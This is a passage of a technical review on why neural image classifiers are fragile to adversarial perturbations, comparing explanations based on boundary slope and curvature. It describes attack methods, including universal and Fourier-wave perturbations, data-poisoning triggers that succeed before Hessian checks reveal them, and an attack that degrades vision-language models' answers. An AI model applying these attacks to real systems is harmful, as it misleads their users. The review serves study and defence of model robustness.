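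The overlap could also come partly from an error. If the code used the unnormalised projector in the printed formula, the gradient itself could be included among the principal directions. S would then contain some adversarial directions by construction.

The small value for image differences is consistent with the same paper's finding that, in ImageNet networks, a random mixture of two images with the same predicted class kept that class about 80% of the time. Large movements between natural images therefore often don't change the predicted class. The brightness gradient is the change produced by shifting a picture slightly. Fawzi and colleagues interpret its small component in S as a sign that the network has learned to ignore such shifts, but 0.22 and 0.24 are weak evidence for this because they are so close to chance.

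### Universal perturbations

If images share sensitive directions, a single perturbation might fool the network on many of them. A universal perturbation is one fixed vector that changes the network's answer for most images. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) shows from the shape of the decision boundary that such vectors exist, first for flat boundaries and then for curved ones.

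For flat boundaries, suppose that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary and that the perpendicular directions at all the images lie in one subspace of m dimensions. A random vector of length t in this subspace has a component of about t/√m along each perpendicular direction, so a length of the order of √m is enough to cross most of the boundaries. Their theorem guarantees a vector of length at most

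√(em) / δ

that changes the label of a fraction 1 − δ of the images when someone either adds or subtracts it. Here e is 2.718. A linear classifier with ten classes has m = 9, so for 90% of the images the limit is 49 times the adversarial distance. Random noise in 3,072 dimensions would have to be about 440 times as long as the adversarial distance to do equally well.

Whether the vector is added or subtracted matters because, in a two-class linear classifier, a step that brings one class closer to the boundary moves the other further away. If the classes are equally common, one fixed vector can therefore fool only half the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also note that the perpendicular directions of deep networks usually span more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the limit large. They conclude that the flat model cannot fully explain how vulnerable these networks are.

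When a boundary bends towards an image along a direction v, steps along v and −v can both cross it, so the sign no longer matters. For example, an image might be 0.1 away from a boundary with a curvature κ of 0.5 along v. If the boundary were flat, a step along v would run parallel to it and never cross. Because the boundary bends, it is ½κt² closer after a step of length t, so the image reaches it at t = √(2 · 0.1/0.5) = 0.63. If the boundary bends towards many images along the same v, a single vector can make the network misclassify all of them.

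The second theorem again places every image at distance 1 from the boundary. It assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, for nearly every image, all but a fraction β of the directions have a curvature of at least κ towards the image. Some vector in the subspace then fools at least 1 − δ − β of the images with a length of at most

√(2 log(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

The term 1/√κ is the distance a sideways step travels before it meets the curved boundary, and the other term allows for vectors that also point slightly away from the boundary. The quadratic approximation behind this formula omits the factor ½ from the Taylor expansion. Restoring it doubles the other term and changes 1/√κ to √(2/κ), which agrees with the example. With or without this factor, stronger shared curvature means shorter universal perturbations.

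To test the assumption, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the projected Hessians at the boundary points of 100 CIFAR-10 training images and took the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues. Unlike S, the subspace they span contains only directions in which the boundary bends towards the images. When they kept its dimension small, the average curvature along random directions within it was clearly positive for unseen images too. This is compatible with the general bias towards negative curvature, because the boundary can bend towards an image along a few directions and away from it along most others.

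Random vectors from this subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of the validation images, although they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images. An earlier algorithm, which builds a universal perturbation by going through the training images one by one, needed at least 2,000 of them to reach a similar rate. Random vectors of the same length from the subspace of perpendicular directions did worse, which favours the curved model, though part of the gap probably comes from the sign problem.

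If almost any vector in the subspace works as a universal perturbation, that also explains why universal perturbations are diverse and why retraining a network on some of them gives little protection against others. Universal perturbations also transfer to some extent between networks, and the leading directions of the subspaces for LeNet and NiN were close to each other. On ImageNet, a direction computed from CaffeNet was also positively curved for VGG-16 in most of the examples examined.

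These results give the best support for the view that curvature makes networks vulnerable, but they concern perturbations much longer than the shortest ones. With a flat boundary, random noise must be 55 to 82 times the adversarial distance to reach the boundary, and a fifth of that is still 11 to 16 times. The shortest perturbation for a single image goes straight to the nearest boundary point, and how the boundary curves there does not change the perturbation's length.

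Other researchers have found universal perturbations from slopes alone. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, treated the network as linear around each image and looked for the vector that most changes a hidden layer's output. With only 64 images, they built perturbations that fooled networks on more than 60% of 50,000 images. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) gives a theoretical explanation for such methods. It scales the gradient at each image to length 1 and finds the directions these gradients share, which contain successful perturbations.

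Linear approximations are most accurate for short perturbations. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measured the angle between adversarial perturbations and the direction in which the network's output changes fastest, averaged over 2,000 test images. Longer perturbations aligned less with this direction for every training method tested. The paper attributes this to the growing deviation from linearity, so curvature probably matters more for universal perturbations than for the much shorter perturbations for single images.

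### The same directions serve classification

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that current networks cannot stay accurate without the shared directions, because they use those directions to classify images correctly.

They computed curved directions separately for each class by moving images of other classes to the boundary with that class, averaging the Hessians there and taking the eigenvectors. They then moved images along single directions and recorded the class scores. Along a class's most positively curved direction, its score rose whether they added or subtracted the vector, until it was the highest. Along negatively curved directions, its score fell relative to the others, and along flat directions the scores hardly changed over a wide range. In one example, the network classified an image of a deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes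 as a frog.

The score curves had nearly the same shape for different images and differed mainly in height. Jetley and colleagues infer that a class score is roughly the sum of two contributions, one from the image's component along the direction and one from the rest of the image. The amount of such a stripe pattern apparently affects the class score in about the same way whatever else is in the image.

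They next kept only the images' components along selected directions. The networks regained much of their accuracy, on both training and test images, with a fairly small number of the most curved directions for each class. Accuracy was far lower with the same number of the flattest directions. It made little difference whether the retained directions had positive or negative curvature. The subspaces most useful for classification also contained the largest shares of the perturbations produced by several attacks.

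Jetley and colleagues got similar results without computing curvature. They stacked DeepFool perturbations for many images into a matrix and ordered its singular vectors by singular value. Again, the leading directions accounted for most of the accuracy. When they confined DeepFool to groups of these directions, it found small perturbations only in subspaces that also contained much of the images' content.

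Part of this result is true by definition, because a direction that does not affect the class scores cannot help with classification or an attack. The definition does not guarantee that the sensitive directions improve accuracy on new images, since they could have reflected only peculiarities of the training set, but they do improve it.

This is consistent with the finding that only 1% of the squared difference between two images lies in S, because images are much longer than adversarial perturbations. In Jetley and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the average image had a length of 26,799 and the average DeepFool perturbation a length of 64. A component that is small relative to an image can therefore still be large relative to a perturbation, and a network can use it to tell classes apart.

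In the same experiment, the researchers tested a defence that discards directions. They shrank 2,000 test images and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet, an older convolutional network. They applied perturbations computed for the network without this resizing, at their original length and several multiples of it. The last three columns give the share of images whose label changed.

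| Width after shrinking | Accuracy without attack | Original attack | Twice as long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (unchanged) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 88.30% |

Shrinking the images seemed to block most of the original attacks, with some loss of accuracy. But perturbations ten times as long, still only about 2% of the length of the images, brought back most of the damage. An attacker who knew about the shrinking could also design perturbations for the directions that remain.

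These experiments support a trade-off between accuracy and robustness for defences that only delete directions, but they do not prove that every accurate classifier must be fragile. A network could use the same directions and respond less steeply along them. Jetley and colleagues attribute the problem to how the network responds to its features.

### Waves as perturbations

Finding the subspaces above requires the network's gradients, but Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, found effective universal perturbations that anyone can write down in advance. These are Fourier waves, which are stripes of a single spatial frequency and orientation that cover the whole image.

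Convolution explains this. A convolutional layer replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere, which amounts to adding up weighted, shifted copies of the picture. Shifting a Fourier wave only multiplies it by a complex number, so if the picture's edges wrap around, the layer turns each wave into a multiple of itself. Fourier waves are therefore eigenvectors of the layer, which amplifies some frequencies more than others.

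Tsuzuku and Sato prove that for a stack of such convolutional layers with no nonlinear steps between them, the most sensitive direction is a single wave with a suitable mixture of colours. If a layer skips pixels to shrink the image, as many do, the most sensitive direction combines a few waves. Because the argument uses only slopes and real networks are not linear, they tested the prediction by experiment.

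Their attack adds the same wave to every image. They choose its frequency by trying the possible ones on a batch of images and keeping the one that changes the most predictions. The frequency is specified by two numbers, one for each axis of the image, and the search needs only the network's predictions. A single wave of at most 10/255 per input value changed about 40% of the predictions of various architectures, and one of 20/255 changed about 70%. Uniform random noise of up to 8/255 changed only 2.4% of the correct predictions of the CIFAR-10 network described at the start. The datasets and networks differ, but the 10/255 wave is only slightly larger than the noise, which is far too little to explain the gap.

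Intermediate frequencies were the most effective. The waves resemble the leading curved directions that Fawzi and colleagues found in LeNet, which looked like Gabor patterns (waves confined to a small patch). This resemblance suggests that a network's architecture, as well as its training data, helps determine which directions are sensitive.

### How many directions are dangerous

The experimenters chose the 200 dimensions of S themselves, and the number of dangerous directions depends on how long a perturbation may be. Paiton and colleagues counted these directions for individual images, using their search for short perturbations perpendicular to one another. They stopped the search after finding 50 such perturbations for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, so 50 is a lower limit for each image.

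The table gives the accuracy of their normally trained ResNet-50 when the attacker may use only the first or only the tenth of these directions.

| Length of perturbation | First direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The network originally classified all 100 images correctly, and the percentages match the share that stayed correct multiplied by the network's overall accuracy of 95.25%. At a perturbation length of 0.1, the network therefore misclassified 46 images in the first direction and 12 in the tenth. At 0.25, it misclassified 98 and 89. For a flat boundary 0.1 away, a perturbation in a random direction would typically need a length of 8.2 to cross it, so even the tenth direction is far more dangerous than a random one.

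The distances grew slowly with each direction, and for the normally trained network, even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. Paiton and colleagues also sampled directions between the axes they had found and usually found the boundary at similar distances. They take this as evidence against two older ideas, that adversarial examples are isolated points and that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary. However, they counted only boundary points with valid pixel values, and for this network as few as 40% of the sampled directions had one.

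A linear classifier could not produce fifty directions. With ten linear logits, an image has nine boundaries with other classes, and every shortest perturbation lies in the span of the nine directions perpendicular to those boundaries. An exact search would therefore find at most nine mutually perpendicular perturbations. The real network's boundaries must bend over the distances involved, unless the search was so inexact that it left parts of the first nine directions unused. Many dangerous directions are better evidence for curvature than the length of the shortest perturbation, because a linear classifier can match that length.

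The number also varies with the data. On MNIST, the same procedure found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, and only a few of these are dangerous at a perturbation length of 2. A perturbation of that length reduced the accuracy of a normally trained network to 1.77% in the first direction, but only to 83.54% in the fifth and 93.55% in the tenth. Paiton and colleagues suggest that the search was harder on MNIST because most pixels are already close to the limits of the permitted range.

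According to Paiton and colleagues, these limits also made earlier counts unreliable. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and many researchers enforce this by clipping, which sets every value outside the range to the nearest limit. Clipping can change the direction of a perturbation. For example, the perturbations (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) are perpendicular. If the image has two pixels, 0.5 and 0, the second perturbation would make a pixel negative, so clipping turns it into (0.3, 0) and the angle between the two shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees.

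In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues counted adversarial directions by constructing perpendicular vectors, then clipping them to the pixel limits before testing. When Paiton and colleagues repeated this for 100 MNIST images, no pair of vectors was still exactly perpendicular after clipping. They found the same problem in a 2018 study by He and colleagues, which measured distances to the boundary in random directions. Paiton and colleagues' own search applies the pixel limits from the start, so its perturbations remain perpendicular. Their criticism is sound, but MNIST is the worst case for clipping, because most of its pixels are black or white and so are already at a limit. The MNIST result doesn't show how wrong the earlier counts were for colour photographs.

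### Vulnerable directions planted by poisoned data

In the experiments so far, researchers looked for vulnerable directions that arose in training without an attacker. In data poisoning, an attacker chooses the direction in advance by adding a pattern, called the trigger, to training images and giving them a false label. The trained network then assigns that label to any image with the trigger. If the Hessian reflects vulnerability, the trigger should appear among its leading eigenvectors.

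*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* confirms this for 110-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With an L-shaped trigger, the top eigenvector of the input Hessian often showed a noisy L in the right place. In one CIFAR-10 series with 1% of the training images poisoned, the largest overlap between the trigger and a leading eigenvector was 0.50, where 1 means identical directions and two random directions would score close to 0. When training also penalised steep input gradients, the overlap rose to 0.94. The best match was sometimes the second or third eigenvector, so looking only at the first can miss the trigger.

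But the attack often worked before the eigenvectors revealed it. As the share of poisoned images grew, the success rate rose first and the overlap followed later. The paper explains this delay with kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts a value from an input's similarity to the training examples and serves as a model of very wide networks. In this model, the poison adds one large eigenvalue,

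λ = R · (change in output)²

where R depends on the kernel, the function that measures similarity. For the exponential kernel, R = r²/ℓ⁴. Here r is the distance between the triggered image and the poisoned examples, and ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades.

If r is much smaller than ℓ, the change in output is still large but λ is nearly zero. For example, with ℓ = 1 and r = 0.1, a change of 1 in the output gives an eigenvalue of 0.01. The triggered image then sits near the top of a smooth bump in the network's output, where the slope is close to zero. The paper argues that real networks come close to this case because their later layers map triggered images from all classes into one compact region.

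The eigenvalue λ in this model is the squared slope of the output, the same kind of term that gives a linear classifier its one positive eigenvalue. The alignment therefore shows that the Hessian can reveal a planted vulnerability, but not that curvature in the logits caused it. The delay shows that a normal-looking spectrum does not rule out high vulnerability to a particular pattern.

### Weak singular directions in vision-language models

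Research on newer models has pointed to directions that at first seem to be the opposite of curved ones. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) examines the weight matrices inside three models that answer questions about pictures (Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5). A weight matrix stretches its input along some directions and shrinks it along others, by factors called singular values. Along the weakest singular directions, it shrinks the input almost to nothing.

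The attack changes a picture so that the model's internal representation of it moves into these weak directions. For Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5, it also pushes the representation away from its original state. The experiment compared each model's answers about what 100 ImageNet pictures showed, with and without the attack. The limit on the change to each input value ranged from 0.002 to 0.005.

On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack lowered a score for similarity of meaning by a further 8% to 20% compared with the best of six other attacks. The advantage was at most 7.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8% on Gemma 3. When the researchers instead steered Qwen2.5-VL's representations into the strongest directions, its answers changed only slightly. An existing attack that does not take singular directions into account also moved representations towards the weak ones in some layers, but not in the attention layers.

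Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues relate the differences between the models to how common very weak directions are in each. They found a singular value below 0.001 in 24.9% of the matrices examined in Qwen2.5-VL, 27.7% in LLaVA-1.5 and 12.2% in Gemma 3. The low proportion in Gemma 3 fits the small effect on that model, but the higher proportion in LLaVA-1.5 contradicts their statement that Qwen2.5-VL has the highest. With three models, the pattern is only suggestive.

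The result is consistent with the account based on curved directions because the two concern different spaces. A curved direction is a change to the pixels along which the whole network's output curves, whereas a weak singular direction is a change to an internal representation that the next matrix shrinks to almost nothing. A barely visible change to the picture can move the representation far along a weak singular direction only if the earlier layers respond strongly to that change, so the direction in pixel space is sensitive.

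A weak direction can even produce curvature. Transformers usually rescale each internal vector to a standard length before passing it to the matrices in question. Suppose a representation has two components, a and b, and the next matrix reads only a. After rescaling to length 1, the output is

a / √(a² + b²)

With a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 1. Raising b to 3 lowers the output to 0.32 because the rescaling shrinks a, even though the matrix gives b zero weight. At b = 0, the output's slope along b is zero and its second derivative is −1, so b is a weak direction of the matrix but a curved direction of the output. It is unknown whether this happens in the three models. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues did not compute the input Hessian, which would show whether their perturbations align with its leading eigenvectors.

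## Slope or curvature as the cause of fragility

*Robustness of classifiers* proves that a linear classifier, which has no curvature, changes its answer under a perturbation about √D times shorter than the random noise needed to do the same. Fragility and the gap between noise and attacks therefore do not require curvature. Curvature could still make deep networks fragile if it brings the boundary much closer to the image than the slope alone would.

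### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the weakness of linear classifiers as the sum of many small changes. Suppose the score is w·x and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε, so every change raises the score. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn.

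A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If a linear score gives each input a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, changing one input by 8/255 moves the score by only 0.0006. Changing every input by 8/255, with signs that match the weights, moves it by 1.93. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by 0.035, 55 times less. Both perturbations change every input by the same amount, so they have the same length.

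The fast gradient sign method applies the same attack to a neural network in a single step, using the signs of the loss gradient in place of the weights. For a logistic regression classifier, it finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. When the attack changed each pixel by up to 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose to 99%. People can see these changes but can still read the digits.

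One objection is that a perturbation might turn the input into a genuine member of the other class, in which case the new answer would be right. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, exclude this case. They assume that the true labels follow a linear rule with weights w*, and allow only perturbations perpendicular to w*, which leave the true score unchanged. A model with weights ŵ can be wrong after such a perturbation of length ε exactly when

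ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|

where ŵ⊥ is the part of ŵ perpendicular to w*. For Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1, the probability that such a perturbation exists is about

2Φ(ε√(D(1 − m²))) − 1

where m is now the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w*. With a cosine of 0.99, the model disagrees with the true rule on only 4.5% of inputs. Yet a perturbation a tenth as long as the input can change its answer for 31% of inputs when D is 784, for 57% when D is 3,072, and for almost all when D is 150,528. If the model matches the true rule perfectly, no such perturbation exists, although the boundary is just as flat. The fragility here comes from a small error in the direction of the slope, and its effect grows with the number of inputs.

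### Evidence that trained networks are nearly linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have the same weakness because they are too linear. Designers choose components such as the ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Goodfellow's team tested a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The fast gradient sign method made it misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits while changing each pixel by at most 0.25. When the team moved one digit further along the attack direction, the logits changed almost linearly.

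A radial basis function network, which is confident only near stored prototypes, misclassified 55.4% of its adversarial digits. Its average confidence in these errors was only 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a maxout network. Deeper networks with quadratic units also resisted the attack, but their training error was high.

The success of a one-step attack shows that the slope at the image is often enough to find an error at that distance, but not that the slope leads to the nearest error, and 0.25 per pixel is a long step. The hypothesis also concerns the networks that training usually produces. According to the same paper, a deep network could in principle be constant around each training image and still separate the classes, which a linear classifier cannot do.

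*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) measured the slope in networks with different input sizes and training methods. To first order, the largest possible rise in the loss is the size of the perturbation times a norm of the gradient. That norm is the gradient's Euclidean length if the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, or the sum of the absolute slopes if the limit applies to each input separately.

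The formula εmn also needs a correction for the size of the weights. A unit with more inputs usually starts training with smaller weights, in proportion to 1/√n, to keep its output at a steady scale. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, so the weights in the earlier example would shrink to a seventh. The attack would then move the score by 13.5 instead of 1.93, which is 7 times as far, whereas the uncorrected formula gives 49 times. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this √n growth for untrained ReLU networks with almost any arrangement of layers, except those with residual connections, which let signals skip layers.

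To test whether the growth survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network for each size. The sum of the absolute slopes and the vulnerability both still grew in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same. The larger images contain no new information, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks. Strong adversarial training removed the growth.

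Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including gradient penalties and adversarial training with one or several steps. When they plotted vulnerability against the average size of the gradient, the results for all the methods fell almost on a single curve. They conclude that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect, though they acknowledge that higher-order terms could dominate for perturbations of finite size.

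The attacks in this experiment changed each input by at most 0.5% of the brightness range, about a sixth of the common limit of 8/255. Since the slope term grows linearly with the length of the perturbation and the curvature term grows with its square, the curvature term would be about six times as large relative to the slope term at the common limit.

### Why random networks are fragile

Networks with random weights have learned nothing, so their fragility must come from their structure and the number of inputs. The linear case is f(x) = w·x with a random w, where the sign of f gives the class. With D inputs, |f(x)| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√D and the slope is ‖w‖, so the boundary is about ‖x‖/√D away from x. For an image with 3,072 inputs and length ‖x‖ = 27.7, this distance is 0.5.

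A nonlinear network behaves the same way if its slope changes little on the way to the boundary. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove this for random convolutional networks with smooth activation functions. Their argument can be followed with simple numbers:

1. The output at the image is at most 1 in absolute value.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least 1.
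3. Within a distance of 2, the gradient changes by at most 1/3.

The slope therefore stays above 2/3 along a path that follows the gradient for a length of 2, so the output changes by at least 4/3, which is enough to reverse its sign. The attack works whether or not the function bends along the way. With somewhat more work, Daniely and Mehalel show that a single straight step is enough.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proved that adversarial perturbations exist for most random, fully connected ReLU networks whose layers get narrower. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to a wide range of layer widths. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but in a wide random network few units are close to switching, so a small perturbation hardly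 changes the gradient as a whole. The result needs a limit on depth, because very deep random networks compute an almost constant function and so have no adversarial examples.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Even for random networks, a proof that adversarial examples exist need not rely on near-linearity. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves it for convolutional ReLU networks using concentration of measure, applied to rotations.

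### Feature compression

A linear classifier has the same ratio between the random noise and the adversarial noise it can tolerate whether its boundary is near the data or far away, so linearity does not explain why the boundary is so near. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar objection, that even an optimal classifier tolerates much more random noise than adversarial noise. The paper therefore compares networks with optimal classifiers under attack.

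The paper's simplest example has as many classes as inputs, and each class consists of one random Gaussian point. With 3,072 inputs, the points are about 78 apart, so a classifier that chooses the nearest point tolerates any perturbation shorter than about 39. The paper compares this classifier with a linear network that outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. A perturbation of length about 2 is typically enough to swap this network's outputs for two classes, and one half as long reaches the decision boundary. Neither of these two lengths grows with the number of inputs.

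The network is fragile because each class's output must be zero at the other 3,071 points. The output's weight vector must therefore be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves only one possible direction. The point for the class has a length of about 55, but its component in this direction is typically only about 1. The output depends on this component alone, so an attacker only has to change that component. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression.

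They attribute fragility to the angle of the gradient more than to its size, but in this example the angle determines the size. The difference between two logits has to change by 2 between points that are 78 apart, so a slope of 0.026 would be enough if the gradient pointed directly from one point to the other. When the gradient is almost perpendicular to that line, the slope has to be about 1.

Feature compression is therefore better understood as a cause of steep slopes than as a separate cause of fragility. The evidence for deep networks is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the theorem for nonlinear networks assumes that a first-order approximation is accurate, and its √D gap comes from treating the gradients as random vectors. The gradients of trained networks may not resemble random vectors.

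### The distance when the loss is curved

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) dispute that linearity is the problem. They approximate the loss by its second-order expansion and ask how far an attacker must move to cause an error. Let c be the rise in loss still needed. With two classes, this is log 2 minus the current loss. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and suppose its eigenvector points along the gradient g. A step of length t in that direction raises the loss by ‖g‖t + ½νt². Setting this equal to c and solving for t gives the distance

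(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

For ν = 0, the distance is simply c/‖g‖. With c = 1, the formula gives:

| Slope ‖g‖ | Largest eigenvalue ν | Distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Raising the eigenvalue from 0 to 4 halves the distance, and so does doubling the slope. The quantity 2νc/‖g‖² determines whether the slope or the curvature matters more. If it is far below 1, the slope alone gives a good estimate of the distance. If it is far above 1, the distance is close to √(2c/ν) and the slope hardly matters.

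If the eigenvector u does not point along the gradient g, the formula gives only a lower limit on the distance, because no direction has both the full slope and the full curvature. Moving along u gives an upper limit, with the smaller slope |g·u| in place of ‖g‖. For ‖g‖ = c = 1, ν = 4 and the cosine of 0.43 between g and u measured in a normally trained network, the distance lies between 0.50 and 0.61.

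Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that linearity helps robustness, while Goodfellow and colleagues attribute fragility to it. The two positions are compatible, because a linear function can be steep or gentle. For a fixed slope, adding curvature reduces the size of the perturbation needed to cause an error. But a steep linear loss can still be more fragile than a gentler curved one. If an error occurs once the loss has risen by 1, a loss with a slope of 2 and no curvature reaches it at a perturbation of size 0.5, while one with a slope of 1 and an eigenvalue of 2 reaches it at 0.62.

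### Where the quadratic approximation fails

The earlier two-class linear classifier showed that the softmax alone can make the second-order estimate too large. The error is even larger when the image is 0.41 from the flat boundary and the logits are scaled up by a factor of 20. The loss gradient's length is then only 0.006 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.12, while the loss must rise by 0.69 for the image to reach the boundary.

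| Estimate based on | Distance |
|---|---|
| Slope of the loss | 115 |
| Slope and curvature of the loss | 3.3 |
| Slope of the logit difference | 0.41 |

The small gradient makes a nearby error seem farther away than it is. Including the curvature brings the estimate much closer to the true distance, even though the logits have no curvature, because the Hessian partly corrects for the softmax's effect. The slope of the logit difference gives the exact distance because that function is linear.

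The quadratic formula can also underestimate the distance to an error. Suppose the slope is 1 until a distance of 0.05, where it jumps to 2 and stays there. The curvature measured with a step of 0.1 is 10. The formula then predicts that the loss will have risen by 1 at a distance of 0.36, but the actual distance is 0.53 because the slope does not keep increasing.

More generally, the logit difference falls to zero between the image and the boundary, so the distance to the boundary equals the logit difference at the image divided by its average slope along the way. Curvature affects this distance only by making the average slope differ from the slope at the image. If a network's logits are nearly flat at an image but the boundary is close, they must curve somewhere in between.

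### One-step and many-step attacks

An attack with many steps recomputes the gradient as it goes, so it gains an advantage when the gradient changes direction. Two small examples show that the largest eigenvalue alone does not predict this advantage. Both have a gradient of (1, 0) and eigenvalues of 4 and 0:

- If the curved direction lies along the gradient, the loss rises by r₁ + 2r₁². A single step of length 1 along the gradient raises it by 3, and no other step of that length does better.
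- If the curved direction is at 45 degrees to the gradient, the loss rises by r₁ + (r₁ + r₂)². The same step raises it by 2, but the best step of length 1 raises it by 2.76. After the single step, the gradient is (3, 2), so it has turned by 34 degrees.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) proves that after a short step in any direction v, the gradient turns by an angle proportional to the size of the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient, where H is the Hessian. Curvature along the gradient makes an attack more effective without giving many-step attacks an advantage.

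Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared attacks on a ResNet-18 before and after adversarial fine-tuning, with a limit of 4/255 per input. The table gives the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under these attacks.

| Attack | Normally trained | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 1 step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
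| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The normally trained network has an accuracy of about 95% without an attack. The slope at the image is therefore enough to cause more than half of the possible errors, while the remaining 38 percentage points require further steps. After fine-tuning, one step causes almost as many errors as twenty, as expected from a nearly linear loss. But the fine-tuned network still makes many errors under attack, so its slope must still be steep enough to cause them.

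The advantage of many-step attacks on the normal network is good evidence that its gradient changes direction. How much that change matters for the shortest perturbations is less clear. An attack at this limit can have a length of 0.87, whereas perturbations of length 0.1 fooled the ResNet-50 tested by Paiton and colleagues on nearly half of the images. Even with linear logits, many-step attacks can have some advantage when there are several rival classes, because the softmax shifts the gradient towards whichever rival's probability is rising.

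In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, training against one-step attacks sometimes made accuracy under many-step attacks fall suddenly to nearly 0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose, in some cases above the accuracy on clean images. One network trained with steps of 8/255 did badly against steps of 2/255 but well against steps of 6/255. If the loss were nearly linear, the longer steps would have done more damage. In another run, the gradients before and after a step began to diverge about 50 batches before one-step and many-step accuracy visibly separated.

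*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that adversarial training can create curvature around data points that makes one-step attacks fail. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) also describes sharp curvature near the image that obscures the direction of the error. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), networks trained against attacks of only one or two steps had jagged loss surfaces and 0% accuracy under the strongest attack. Weak attacks miss errors in these networks because of the curvature, so a small loss gradient, or good accuracy against a one-step attack, is poor evidence of robustness.

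### Why slope and curvature are hard to tell apart

Whether a classifier appears curved also depends on which output one measures. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) analyses two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread in every direction. The ideal classifier under cross-entropy has a linear logit, but its probability is strongly curved and steepest at the boundary. If the logit's slope is 4, the probability's slope is 1 at the boundary and 0.07 at a distance of 1. Training with squared error instead makes the logit steepest at the boundary, without moving the boundary.

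The softmax turns the slope of the logits into curvature of the loss, so slope and curvature are tied even more closely in the Hessian of the loss. Across networks with steeper and steeper logits, vulnerability could rise with both slope and curvature. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability plotted against gradient size fell on nearly a single curve, but the plot would look much the same if curvature had caused part of the vulnerability.

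## What happens when the curved directions are flattened

Comparing existing networks cannot separate the effects of slope and curvature, but researchers can change a network's curvature and measure how far the decision boundary moves. The result is evidence that curvature causes fragility only if the slope stays about the same.

### Adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 images perturbed with DeepFool. They did this instead of adversarially training a network from scratch so that they could isolate the effect of the adversarial images. Accuracy under a 20-step attack that could change each input value by at most 4/255 rose from 0.2% to 56.9%. The eigenvalues of the input Hessian also became much smaller. The original network's eigenvalues are plotted on an axis that reaches 4, while the fine-tuned network's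 fit on an axis from −0.04 to 0.06.

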